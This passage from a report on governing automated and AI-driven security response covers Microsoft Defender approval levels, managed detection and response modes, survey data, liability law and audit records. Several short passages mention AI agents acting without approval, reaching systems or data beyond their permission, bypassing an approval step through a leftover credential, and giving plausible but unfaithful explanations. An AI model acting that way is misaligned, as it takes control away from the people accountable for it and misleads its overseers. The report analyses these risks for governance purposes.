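The second feature, attack disruption, combines signals from several Microsoft products to find the machines and accounts an attacker is using, then contains them. According to Microsoft, it can block communication with a device, disable an account, or stop an account from being used on protected machines. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Defender Brings Automated Attack Disruption to Endpoints* (2023) reported that the endpoint version is on by default. In May 2026, Microsoft added a preview capability that automatically isolates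 the compromised machine itself.

The approval levels for Microsoft's attack disruption are misleading. Microsoft says that attack disruption still acts without approval on devices set to a "semi" level. To exempt a group of devices, an administrator has to choose "no automated response", which also turns off automated investigation for them. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* describes the strictest "semi" level as requiring approval for all remediation actions. "Remediation" probably means the file actions that follow an investigation, but a company could easily choose this level for its servers and mistakenly believe that a person would approve every action.

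| | Automated investigation | Attack disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Full automation for newer customers without device groups, approval for every file for older ones | On |
| Actions | Dealing with malicious files | Containing or isolating devices, disabling or containing accounts, blocking IP addresses |
| Approver | At "semi" levels, staff with the necessary Defender permissions | None |
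| Exclusions | Device groups | Device groups, accounts and IP addresses |
| How to undo an action | Through Defender's Action center | Release the device or re-enable the account. Automatic isolation also ends by itself |

A company can use Defender's attack disruption only at Zeltser's L4. It cannot choose L2, where Defender would prepare the containment and wait for a person to approve it.

### Exclusions for critical systems

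Defender will not currently isolate the payments server automatically, because Microsoft supports automatic isolation only on workstations. It might still block other machines from communicating with the server or disable the account that runs the payment software, and either action could stop card payments.

To prevent this, the company would have to exclude the server's device group, the account and probably the server's IP address. Anyone with the Security Administrator role can add or remove these exclusions, whether or not the head of payments agrees. Even with the exclusions in place, the account may not be fully protected. Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions* warns that account exclusions do not apply to responses triggered by custom detections. To turn attack disruption off completely, a company has to open a support case.

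Microsoft discourages exclusions and gives a reason for acting on critical systems. DorFenigshtein (2025) points out in a Microsoft blog post, *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity*, that such systems usually have less routine activity, so an alert on one is more likely to be real. In the threshold formula, a critical server therefore tends to have a higher probability of compromise, *p*, as well as a higher cost of wrong isolation, *C*. Whether the software should act alone depends on which rises more.

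Microsoft partly avoids this problem by choosing a less disruptive action. On a domain controller, a server that checks sign-ins for much of a company, Defender can contain the compromised user and leave the server running. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* also reports that containment can vary with a device's role. DorFenigshtein claims that Microsoft's approach disrupted attacks on critical systems several days earlier in 40% of the incidents where it acted, but does not give the number of incidents or the rate of wrong actions.

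Microsoft claims a confidence level of at least 99% for containment in general. It uses the term to mean precision, the share of actions that hit a real attack. This exceeds even the 90.9% threshold calculated for the payments server at month-end, but it is an average over Microsoft's customers, based on Microsoft's own classification of the incidents. If one containment in a thousand involved a payments server and half of those were wrong, those errors would lower the average by only 0.05 percentage points. The payments company needs to know how often Defender is wrong about servers like its own.

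Microsoft's main example of automatic isolation comes from QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. A user opened a malicious file, and Defender isolated the workstation 128 seconds after the first detection. The decision took 102 seconds and the isolation took 26. In the invented timeline for the payments server, reaching an approver and isolating the machine took 13 minutes. QNET's case shows how fast the feature can be, but Microsoft chose the case, and a mistake on one workstation would have done little harm.

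### How customers undo an automatic action

An automatic isolation ends after a set period, and security staff can end it sooner. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* gives the same account of the preview. The time limit prevents a long outage if staff forget to release a machine that was isolated by mistake. But a machine may also return to the network before anyone has finished investigating it, and Microsoft warns that releasing a machine too early could let the attacker resume.

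Other software can also undo a containment by accident. Microsoft gives the example of a script that regularly enables any disabled accounts belonging to active employees. Such a script could re-enable an account that Defender had disabled because an attacker was using it. Staff who look only at the Action center might not notice, because it lists past actions without showing whether they are still in force. Microsoft has added a separate status column, also in preview, that shows whether they are.

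### Check Point and Palo Alto Networks

Some products let a customer require approval for isolation specifically. Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* describes an automation that isolates devices on which Defender has found a severe infection. The customer chooses whether isolation is automatic or needs an administrator's approval, and how long it lasts. This choice is much closer to the one between L2 and L3 in the invented grant, although the approver is an administrator rather than the manager who bears the consequences.

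Palo Alto Networks offers a playbook for isolating a machine through Defender, which customers can use as part of their own policy. Its inputs are details that identify the machine and a choice between full isolation, the default, and selective isolation. They do not include an approver, a second detection or a payment batch, so the customer would have to check those elsewhere in the workflow before the playbook runs. This takes more work than choosing a level from a menu, but it lets the customer write the rule it wants.

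### What the settings leave out of a grant

The payments company's grant contains several limits that Defender's settings for attack disruption cannot express.

| Limit | Nearest Defender setting | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The duty manager approves isolation | Exclude the server and let staff isolate it by hand | Staff with the permission can act without the manager |
| No isolation without approval at month-end or during a batch | Move the server to another device group by hand | A link to the calendar or the payment system |
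| A second tool confirms encryption | Microsoft's own confidence requirement | A way to require evidence from a particular tool |
| The grant expires on 31 March 2027 | Each automatic isolation ends by itself | An end date for the authority to isolate |

The company's separate cap of five isolations an hour across all its agents has no equivalent in these settings either.

The time limit in the expiry row restricts how long one mistaken isolation lasts, but Defender can still isolate another machine the next day, and also the day after the grant expires.

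Supplier updates can also cause drift. If nobody reads the release notes, a company that accepted attack disruption when it could only contain devices and accounts may later find that the feature also isolates workstations.

To apply its full grant, the payments company would probably exclude the server from Defender's automatic response and send every isolation command through its own enforcement point. It would lose Defender's automated investigation on that server, though its security agent could do much of the investigation instead.

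### Managed detection and response

Instead of running their own security operations centre at night, many companies buy managed detection and response, in which an outside provider watches their systems and responds to attacks. The provider needs technical permission to isolate machines and disable accounts, but the customer can keep the authority to decide when to do so, or delegate some or all of it to the provider.

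The security company Sophos calls these choices response modes. In its *Managed Detection and Response and Managed Detection and Response Plus*, revised on 9 October 2026, a customer that selects "Authorize" lets Sophos act first and report afterwards. Under "Collaborate", Sophos may investigate, query machines and collect evidence, but it needs written consent before it contains a threat. Under "Notify Only", it investigates and gives advice.

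Microsoft's equivalent service, Defender Experts for XDR, has a more cautious default, initially asking customers for permission to investigate and guide their response. Microsoft recommends that customers also let its experts act directly. With that second permission, the experts can isolate machines, quarantine files and disable accounts. Microsoft's *Understanding managed response* explains that customers can limit this permission only by excluding particular devices and users, not by forbidding individual actions.

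| | Sophos | Microsoft Defender Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Provider acts, then reports | Authorize | "Respond directly to active threats" |
| Provider asks before containment | Collaborate | Not offered action by action |
| Provider only advises | Notify Only | "Investigate incidents and guide my responses", or any excluded device or user |
| Customer does not answer | Under Collaborate, containment waits unless the customer has chosen otherwise | Action on an excluded device or user waits for the customer |

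The company would want the provider to isolate office laptops at once but ask before touching the payments server, and neither service quite allows this. Sophos' terms describe the mode as a single choice for the customer. Microsoft can treat the laptops and the server differently, but once the server is on the exclusion list, the company has to isolate it without help from Microsoft's experts.

Sophos says customers can exclude sensitive devices from its remote-access tool. That exclusion may not prevent an outage caused by isolating a payments server, because Sophos lists isolation and remote access as separate supported actions.

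Sophos defines a response action as one it takes manually or through its automated systems. A customer that selects "Authorize" expecting an experienced analyst to act may therefore also be giving standing authority to Sophos's software.

### When the provider cannot reach the customer

Sophos' "Collaborate then Authorize" option lets the company act as though the customer had selected "Authorize" if it makes reasonable attempts to contact everyone on the customer's list and nobody acknowledges them. Sophos' *MDR threat response* describes these attempts as phone calls.

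This option permits action when no one responds, which the invented grant does not allow, so the payments company should leave it off unless the chief operating officer and the head of payments agree to it. The terms also do not specify how many minutes must pass before the authority transfers.

Sophos' condition for acting without consent is the lack of an acknowledgement, not the lack of a decision. If the duty manager answers at 02:17, says "let me check" and goes back to sleep, Sophos has an acknowledgement but no consent. Read literally, the condition would give Sophos less authority than if the manager had never picked up. The company should agree with Sophos beforehand how to handle such a call.

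The terms require at least one primary and one alternate contact, each with the authority and the technical and business knowledge to approve response actions. Many companies would list two security analysts. At the payments company, neither analyst would have the authority to accept the outage, even if they answered quickly.

The time limits in Sophos's contract are long compared with the speed of an attack. Customers agree to make reasonable efforts to acknowledge a serious case within 60 minutes. Under the more expensive of its two services, Sophos commits to respond within 60 minutes in 90% of serious cases each month. Starting to contact the customer counts as a response, and the 60 minutes begin only when Sophos staff classify the case as serious. Sophos and the customer could therefore each take nearly an hour without missing their targets.

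At the $20,000 a minute assumed earlier, one hour of delay costs $1.2 million. If Sophos misses its monthly target in more than three months of a rolling year, the customer can claim a credit of at most $5,000. Sophos also aims for a faster first action, within 30 minutes, but doesn't guarantee it.

Microsoft's service has no comparable option for an excluded server. Its experts publish the recommended action and mark the incident "Awaiting Customer Action". The customer's contacts receive an email and, if they have set it up, a Teams message. Microsoft recommends that these contacts always be available, but their phone numbers are optional. Without a phone number, nobody might see the recommendation for the payments server until morning.

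### Access that is wider than the service

An outside provider may hold more technical permission than its work requires. A Microsoft customer can limit which assets Defender Experts analysts are supposed to work on, but Microsoft says the analysts still have access to the customer's entire tenant, meaning the whole account and the systems managed through it.

Microsoft does restrict this access in other ways, by requiring its analysts to request it for a case and by limiting how long each role lasts. However, Microsoft's own internal system approves the requests. Its approval can show that an analyst has a good reason to work on the case, but not that the customer has agreed to stop card payments.

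Many small firms hire a managed service provider to run their IT, and that provider may buy security monitoring from a third company. Thread publishes a service-desk procedure for providers that use Arctic Wolf for this monitoring. Before acting, staff check a matrix of which actions Arctic Wolf may take alone, such as containing a machine, which need the service provider's approval, and which only the service provider may take, such as changing a firewall.

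The firm that would lose its card payments may not be listed as an approver in that matrix. Sophos' terms similarly require the managed service provider to act as the contact for its customers. The provider's approval is valid only if its contract with the firm delegates the decision to the provider.

### Policies that change with the hour or the machine

Other providers set conditions closer to those in the payments grant. An example policy from Deepwatch requires an analyst's approval for host isolation during business hours but lets its service act autonomously at night and on weekends. This gives the software the most freedom when people are slowest to respond. However, the policy keeps company servers on "monitor only" at all times, so someone at the company would still have to be awake to contain the payments server at 02:10.

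Field Effect makes nearly the opposite choice for servers. Its *Active Response* lists four policies (Off, Limited, Balanced and Aggressive), with Balanced as the default. *Response Policies* gives isolating compromised servers as an example of a response under Balanced, though analysts are supposed to consider the effect on the business. Customers can exclude critical systems. A customer that moved from Deepwatch's example policy to Field Effect's default could therefore delegate server isolation without anyone having discussed it.

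Rapid7 also asks customers to list critical servers and users that its analysts should not quarantine. Rapid7's *Eligibility Requirements* caps the list at 1,000 assets and 1,000 users, so a large company that wanted to protect every important server could exceed the limit. Rapid7 says an older version of the service lets customers speed up or cancel a containment already in progress, but a customer can cancel one only if someone is available to do it.

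CrowdStrike's *Falcon Complete* describes playbooks that isolate compromised machines "at machine speed" and promises that human authority remains central to every outcome. Both claims can be true if experts approved the playbooks in advance. But those experts work for CrowdStrike, so their approval cannot replace the customer's agreement to accept an outage.

### What companies report in surveys

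In the 2026 SANS AI Survey, 41% of organisations reported using generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, and another 39% reported using it informally with no policy. The question covers any security use, including summarising alerts, so the 39% are not necessarily letting agents isolate machines without rules. A strict policy on AI use also does not necessarily cover who may decide to stop a service.

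A survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, which Help Net Security reported in October 2026, asked more directly about delegation. 70% said that AI now handles some decisions and actions that had needed a person's approval a year earlier. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, but the wording creates much more uncertainty, because a company that stopped requiring a person's approval for minor refunds would answer yes, as would one that let an agent shut down servers.

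About three in ten respondents would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment (the live systems a business depends on) with nobody checking its work. This measures willingness, not how many companies have deployed such an agent. Investigating an alert is also far less risky than changing a live system. The 70% figure describes what respondents say they already do, but not specifically in security.

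Three-quarters of the organisations had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter reported an agent that started an action nobody had approved, and similar shares reported agents that connected to systems without security approval or accessed data they should not have. Help Net Security attributes these problems to agents' new authority. The figures are consistent with that, but they do not show whether companies that delegated more had more incidents.

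Among respondents, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Without a full record of those actions, an accountable person would have little evidence for deciding whether to renew or lower a grant.

Help Net Security does not name the survey's sponsor. Its only commentator is Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells software that restricts what systems can reach, so the emphasis on limiting access suits his employer. The respondents also judged their own organisations and may have overstated how much control they have.

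In *MCP and the Agentic SOC*, published by Splunk, Baez recommends a more cautious order, in which an agent first gathers evidence and stops for an analyst's approval, and the company later lets it take some lower-risk actions alone. Blocking business-critical infrastructure may always need authorisation. Many companies seem to have been less cautious, since 62% of respondents in the survey agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

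About a quarter of respondents chose explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, making it the least chosen option. Nandakumara says this is because nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow, so companies plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better but rarely do. He suggests writing down the three or four things the agent needs to do and limiting it to those. The payments agent's grant already permits only about that many actions.

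## Who answers for the agent's decision

Suppose the alert at 02:10 was false because a software update had renamed the files. The operations director approved isolation at 02:21, and card payments stayed offline for three hours. People who ask whose fault it was may mean any of four things: who configured the access, who granted the authority, who approved the isolation, or who is liable for the loss. The answers would be different if the agent had acted without waiting for approval.

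| Question | The director approved the isolation | The agent bypassed the approval step |
|---|---|---|
| Who configured the access? | The engineer who gave Machine.Isolate to the enforcement point | The engineer who restored Machine.Isolate to the agent's own account and forgot to remove it |
| Who granted the authority? | The chief operating officer, with the agreement of the head of payments | Nobody, because the grant requires approval |
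| Who approved the action? | The operations director | Nobody |
| Who is liable for other people's losses? | The company, if it broke a contract or was careless | The company, with a much weaker defence |

A mistaken isolation doesn't prove that anyone decided badly, because even a well-chosen threshold allows some mistakes. The bypass is different because the engineer's error had removed the company's main safeguard before the alert arrived.

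Most of the loss is the company's own lost sales, which it can recover only if a supplier broke its contract or was otherwise at fault. Liability concerns other people's losses, such as those of business customers who could not trade that night. Their contracts with the company will usually matter more than the law of negligence, since courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial harm.

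### Why the software is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person who acts for another, called the principal, and can change the principal's legal position, for example by signing a contract. The agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, based on the principal's words or conduct, that the principal wants it done. Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led an outsider to believe. If a company gives someone the title of purchasing manager, a supplier can often hold the company to an order that the manager had no internal permission to place.

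Apparent authority could decide who pays if the payments company uses a managed service such as Sophos's, which asks customers to list contacts who can approve a response. Suppose the company lists a security analyst who has no authority over card payments, and the analyst approves an isolation by phone. The analyst has exceeded the company's internal limits, but by listing the analyst, the company told Sophos it could rely on their approval. The company would therefore struggle to recover the lost sales from Sophos by arguing that the analyst lacked authority.

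The security agent has neither kind of authority in the legal sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US common law that courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A legal agent is a person who consents to act, owes the principal duties of loyalty and care, and may have to pay for breaking them. Software can do none of these things. The company's grant is therefore a management document and transfers no responsibility to the software.

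Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms. If the invoice agent renews the document-signing subscription, the vendor can probably hold the company to the renewal, although nobody there authorised it.

A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline denied liability for the chatbot's information. The tribunal thought this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, rejected the argument and awarded the passenger damages.

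Courts don't need to treat software that chooses its own steps as a separate party, even though it is an unusual instrument. When it takes a step that nobody at the company expected, they can ask whether the harm was foreseeable, so that the company isn't held responsible unfairly.

### What European law requires of management

If the company operated in the European Union, its management would probably have duties under one of two cybersecurity laws. The NIS2 directive covers larger organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms, including licensed payment institutions, and its risk-management and reporting rules replace those of NIS2 for these firms. Having a payments server does not by itself make a retailer a financial firm.

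Article 20 of NIS2, as reproduced in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, requires management bodies to approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures and oversee their implementation. Their members must also take training, and member states must make it possible to hold management liable if the organisation breaks the rules on those measures. A board need not approve each isolation, but permission for software to interrupt a critical service is plausibly one of the measures it must approve. A board that didn't know about that permission would have difficulty defending its oversight.

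Under Article 32 of the European Union's directive, people who represent an organisation, take decisions on its behalf or control it must have the power to ensure that it complies, and national law must make it possible to hold them liable if they fail in their duty to do so.

For "essential entities", the most closely supervised group, national law must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For "important entities", the figures are €7 million or 1.4%. These fines are for failures in risk management or reporting, so a single mistaken isolation would not be enough to incur one. Regulators must also consider negligence and what the organisation did to prevent or limit the damage. They can seek a temporary ban on an essential entity's chief executive, but only after the organisation has missed a deadline to fix its failings, and the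 ban ends once it has fixed them.

DORA puts the duty on the board even more directly. Under Article 5, the management body bears "the ultimate responsibility" for managing the firm's ICT risk, the risk from its computers and networks (Advisera, *Article 5*). *DORA Management Body Requirements* (Few-Wiegratz, 2026) describes the board's duties as non-delegable and notes that regulators may penalise individual members, subject to national law. The publisher, SureCloud, sells compliance software, but this reading fits the wording of Article 5.

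Buying a security service does not change this. Under the European Union's DORA, a financial firm remains "fully responsible" for its obligations when it uses outside ICT services. After a major incident, the firm must send its regulator an initial notification, an intermediate report and, once it has analysed the root cause, a final report. For payment institutions, these rules cover operational incidents as well as security ones. A payment institution could therefore have to report a serious outage that its own agent caused by mistake, even if no attacker was involved.

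A financial firm might need to change the invented grant to comply with DORA. According to FMA's *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator, firms must keep ICT risk management, control and internal audit suitably separate, and a security chief may perform the control function only with enough independence. In the grant, the security chief answers for the agent and judges whether it has earned more freedom, so someone else at the firm should check that judgement.

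### Whether the AI Act requires human oversight

Neither NIS2 nor DORA specifies whether a person must approve an isolation. The EU's AI Act has rules on human oversight, which ZeroHunt's *AI Act high risk systems* stresses are binding, but they apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under Articles 14 and 26, people must be able to understand such a system's output, overrule it and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The payments company's approval process comes fairly close to this standard, but the Act probably doesn't require it.

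An AI system can be high-risk because of its use (Annex III) or because it is part of a regulated product (Annex I). The relevant Annex III use is critical infrastructure, where the system must be a "safety component" in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Card payments are not on that list. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) adds that a member state must have formally designated the organisation as a critical entity.

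Defensive agents have a further exemption. Recital 55 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" from the safety components of critical infrastructure. The exemption can cover software that acts on threats as well as software that only reports them. The European Commission's examples of exempt systems include an AI honeypot, a decoy for attackers, that identifies and neutralises threats in real time. The payments agent would therefore not become high-risk merely because it isolates machines instead of only recommending their isolation.

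The exemption is less certain for an agent that can isolate computers at a power station. The European Commission's page of examples, *Critical Infrastructure*, exempts a cybersecurity monitor for electricity grids, but describes a monitor that alerts staff and operates independently of the systems that control physical equipment. An agent that can disconnect those systems does not fit that description. On the same page, a system that detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown is high-risk. If one agent did both jobs, its purpose would no longer be solely cybersecurity.

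A recent amendment leaves some doubt here too. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed "safety function" to a purpose, set by the system's provider, of preventing or mitigating risks to the health and safety of people or property. But the amended definition of a safety component, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also includes a component whose failure endangers people or property, and a mistaken isolation at a power station could endanger both. Recital 55 favours the exemption, but recitals guide the interpretation of EU law and cannot override its articles.

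Annex I is a separate route to high-risk status, mainly for AI in products such as medical devices and radio equipment. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes an earlier document in which the Commission expected AI cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices to be high-risk. That document predates the amended definition, so it is a poor guide to how regulators will treat such components now. It also concerned components built into devices, not a security agent that runs outside an ordinary server and isolates it.

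The July 2026 amendment also postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), Annex III systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. The draft guidelines could still change. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026) says that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, and that regulators will use the guidelines as their starting point even though they are not law.

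The 02:21 approval for the payments server is thus a safeguard the company chose under its general duties, and the company could lawfully choose a different one. If it gives the agent other work, it should check again whether the agent is high-risk. Annex III also covers systems that monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour, so an agent that scored staff as possible insider threats might be high-risk.

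### California's rule on autonomous AI

Suppose a business customer sues the payments company in California over the outage. *Civil Code section 1714.46* (Public.Law), which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

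The statute does not make the company liable for everything its agent does. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill gives the existing rule: people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The customer would still need to show that the company failed to use such care, or rely on the contract. Under the statute, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant may still argue points including causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

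The company could argue, for example, that the customer's own systems were already down at 02:10, so isolating the payments server caused no loss. If an attacker had planted the evidence, the company could ask the court to assign part of the fault to the attacker, though that argument would be weaker if the company had ignored warnings about prompt injection. The company would find it even harder to argue that the outage was unforeseeable, because it had let software disconnect the server.

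The statute probably changes little for companies that merely use AI, since courts already tend to treat software as its user's tool. It matters more when several companies are involved. The agent's developer and the payments company might each want to blame the agent's autonomy, but the statute doesn't allow either to do so. They can still blame each other, and the court would then examine who chose the settings and what each company promised in the contract.

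### A named individual in UK finance

Britain's financial regulators can hold individual managers responsible as well as firms. Under the senior managers regime, which covers banks, insurers and many other financial firms, people in the most senior roles need a regulator's approval and have a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager, but it must show that the manager failed to take the steps someone in that position could reasonably have taken. A company that only processes payments may fall outside the regime.

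Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Help Net Security that the UK regime and APRA, Australia's prudential regulator, both expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes. The UK regime predates AI agents, but a case involving an ordinary computer failure shows how it might apply to them. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's disastrous 2018 move to a new computer system. He had not done enough to ensure that the supplier running the move was ready. A security chief who gave an agent more autonomy because its vendor claimed 99% accuracy might face a similar charge.

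### Systems the company does not control

The company cannot grant its agent authority over a system that the company has no right to control. Suppose the payments agent traces the ransomware to a server that holds the company's stolen files, and finds the server's password inside the malware. The server belongs to a dental practice that the same criminals have hacked. The company may block the connection at its own firewall, but it may not log in to the practice's server and delete the files, no matter how senior the person who approves it is.

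Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control access of that kind and has no consent from someone who is. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access to computers without authorisation. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI could authorise its agents to attack its own test systems, but an attack on Hugging Face required Hugging Face's consent.

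These offences generally require intent or knowledge, which software does not have. An accidental intrusion might therefore lead to a claim for damages but no prosecution. The company's position would be worse if it had told the agent, in a signed grant, to disable attackers' servers, because the grant would be evidence of intent.

A company often has authority over only part of a system it uses every day. It can isolate a virtual server that it rents from a cloud provider, but not the physical machine underneath, which other customers may share. A supplier's contract may let the company disable only its own users' accounts on the supplier's platform. Network addresses are an especially unreliable way to identify the company's systems, because a cloud provider can reassign an address that belonged to the company last month. The enforcement point should therefore check each target against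 a current list of systems the company controls and reject any target it cannot confirm.

### Accountable person or scapegoat

Security chiefs have reason to be nervous about signing a grant. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine cites a 2026 Splunk report in which 78% of them were concerned about personal liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier. These figures don't show that regulators or courts are punishing more security chiefs, and the piece acknowledges that no court has yet decided a major case on executives' liability for an agent's actions. Still, the Splunk adviser writing in TechRadar expects that security chiefs will usually be the ones explaining an AI system's behaviour to the board or a regulator.

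A company may choose the accountable person for convenience. The security chief could lose their job after the chief operating officer set an ambitious ceiling, the vendor changed the product, and an engineer left a credential in the wrong place. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) describes how people can absorb the blame for automated systems over which they had little control. The operations director, as the approver, is exposed in the same way, because they had only a few minutes in the middle of the night to judge evidence that someone else had gathered.

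But if nobody has to answer for the decision, everyone in that chain can blame someone else. The better reply to the worry is to hold someone responsible who has real power over the grant. That person should be able to refuse the grant at the start, tighten its conditions, and withdraw it without first asking the people who benefit from it. NIS2 similarly requires the people it makes liable to have the power to ensure compliance.

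By this test, the security chief in the invented grant should answer for how the agent works below the ceiling. If the chief raises isolation to L3 after two careless exercises and the agent then stops card payments for no reason, the chief should answer for having raised it. If the ceiling was too high, the chief operating officer and the head of payments should answer for it, since the chief could not change it. An engineer who left the agent with its own credential made a mistake, but whoever decided not to pay for nightly credential checks may bear more of the responsibility.

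The security chief must also be able to use the power to withdraw the grant. A chief who would be dismissed because withdrawing it left the night shift short of staff has that power only on paper. If the chief objects to a ceiling in writing and senior management overrules the objection, management should take responsibility for the result.

Approvers also need protection because if the company disciplines the operations director for a reasonable approval that turned out wrong, the next director will refuse or not answer the phone. If the server really has ransomware, that could do far more harm than a needless outage. The company should judge the decision by what the director could have known at 02:21, so it needs a record of what was on the director's screen.

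### The records that show who decided

The Infosecurity Magazine article argues that documented decision rights, tested escalation paths and written proof of ownership protect a security chief better than more security tools. Such documents show how the company meant decisions to be made. An investigator also needs records from the systems involved to find out what happened in a particular incident.

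| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Who gave the agent access? | Who registered its account, who consented to Machine.Isolate, and every later change |
| Who granted the authority? | The signed grant in force at 02:10, the board policy behind it, and any objections |
| What did the software check? | The version of the rule, and the values it received for payment batches and month-end |
| What did the approver know? | The original alert, the agent's summary, and the exact screen the approver saw |
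| Who approved or refused? | The person's verified identity, the time, the command's digest, and any unanswered calls |
| What did the agent do? | Its model version, instructions and stored notes, and every command it sent |
| When did the outage start and end? | The endpoint software's confirmation of isolation and of release |

Financial firms must already keep some of these records. Title II of the technical standards under DORA requires a firm's ICT security policies to show the date the management body formally approved them. Under NIS2, regulators can demand evidence that an organisation has implemented its cybersecurity policies.

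The company should store copies of the records where neither the agent nor anyone named in the grant can change them, and set every system to the same clock. If the approval system's clock runs five minutes ahead of Defender's, the director's approval can appear to come after the isolation even if it came before. The file should include the agent's explanation of its reasoning, but investigators should give more weight to the commands, because a language model can produce a convincing reason that had little to do with its action.

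Detailed records can also hurt the company, because a customer's lawyers may obtain them and find a warning that management ignored. Some managers will therefore want to write less down, but that would leave the accountable person with no way to prove who overruled them and the company with little evidence that it took reasonable care. The company can test its records before it needs them by asking someone who was not on duty to reconstruct a past decision to isolate a laptop from the files alone, including who approved it.
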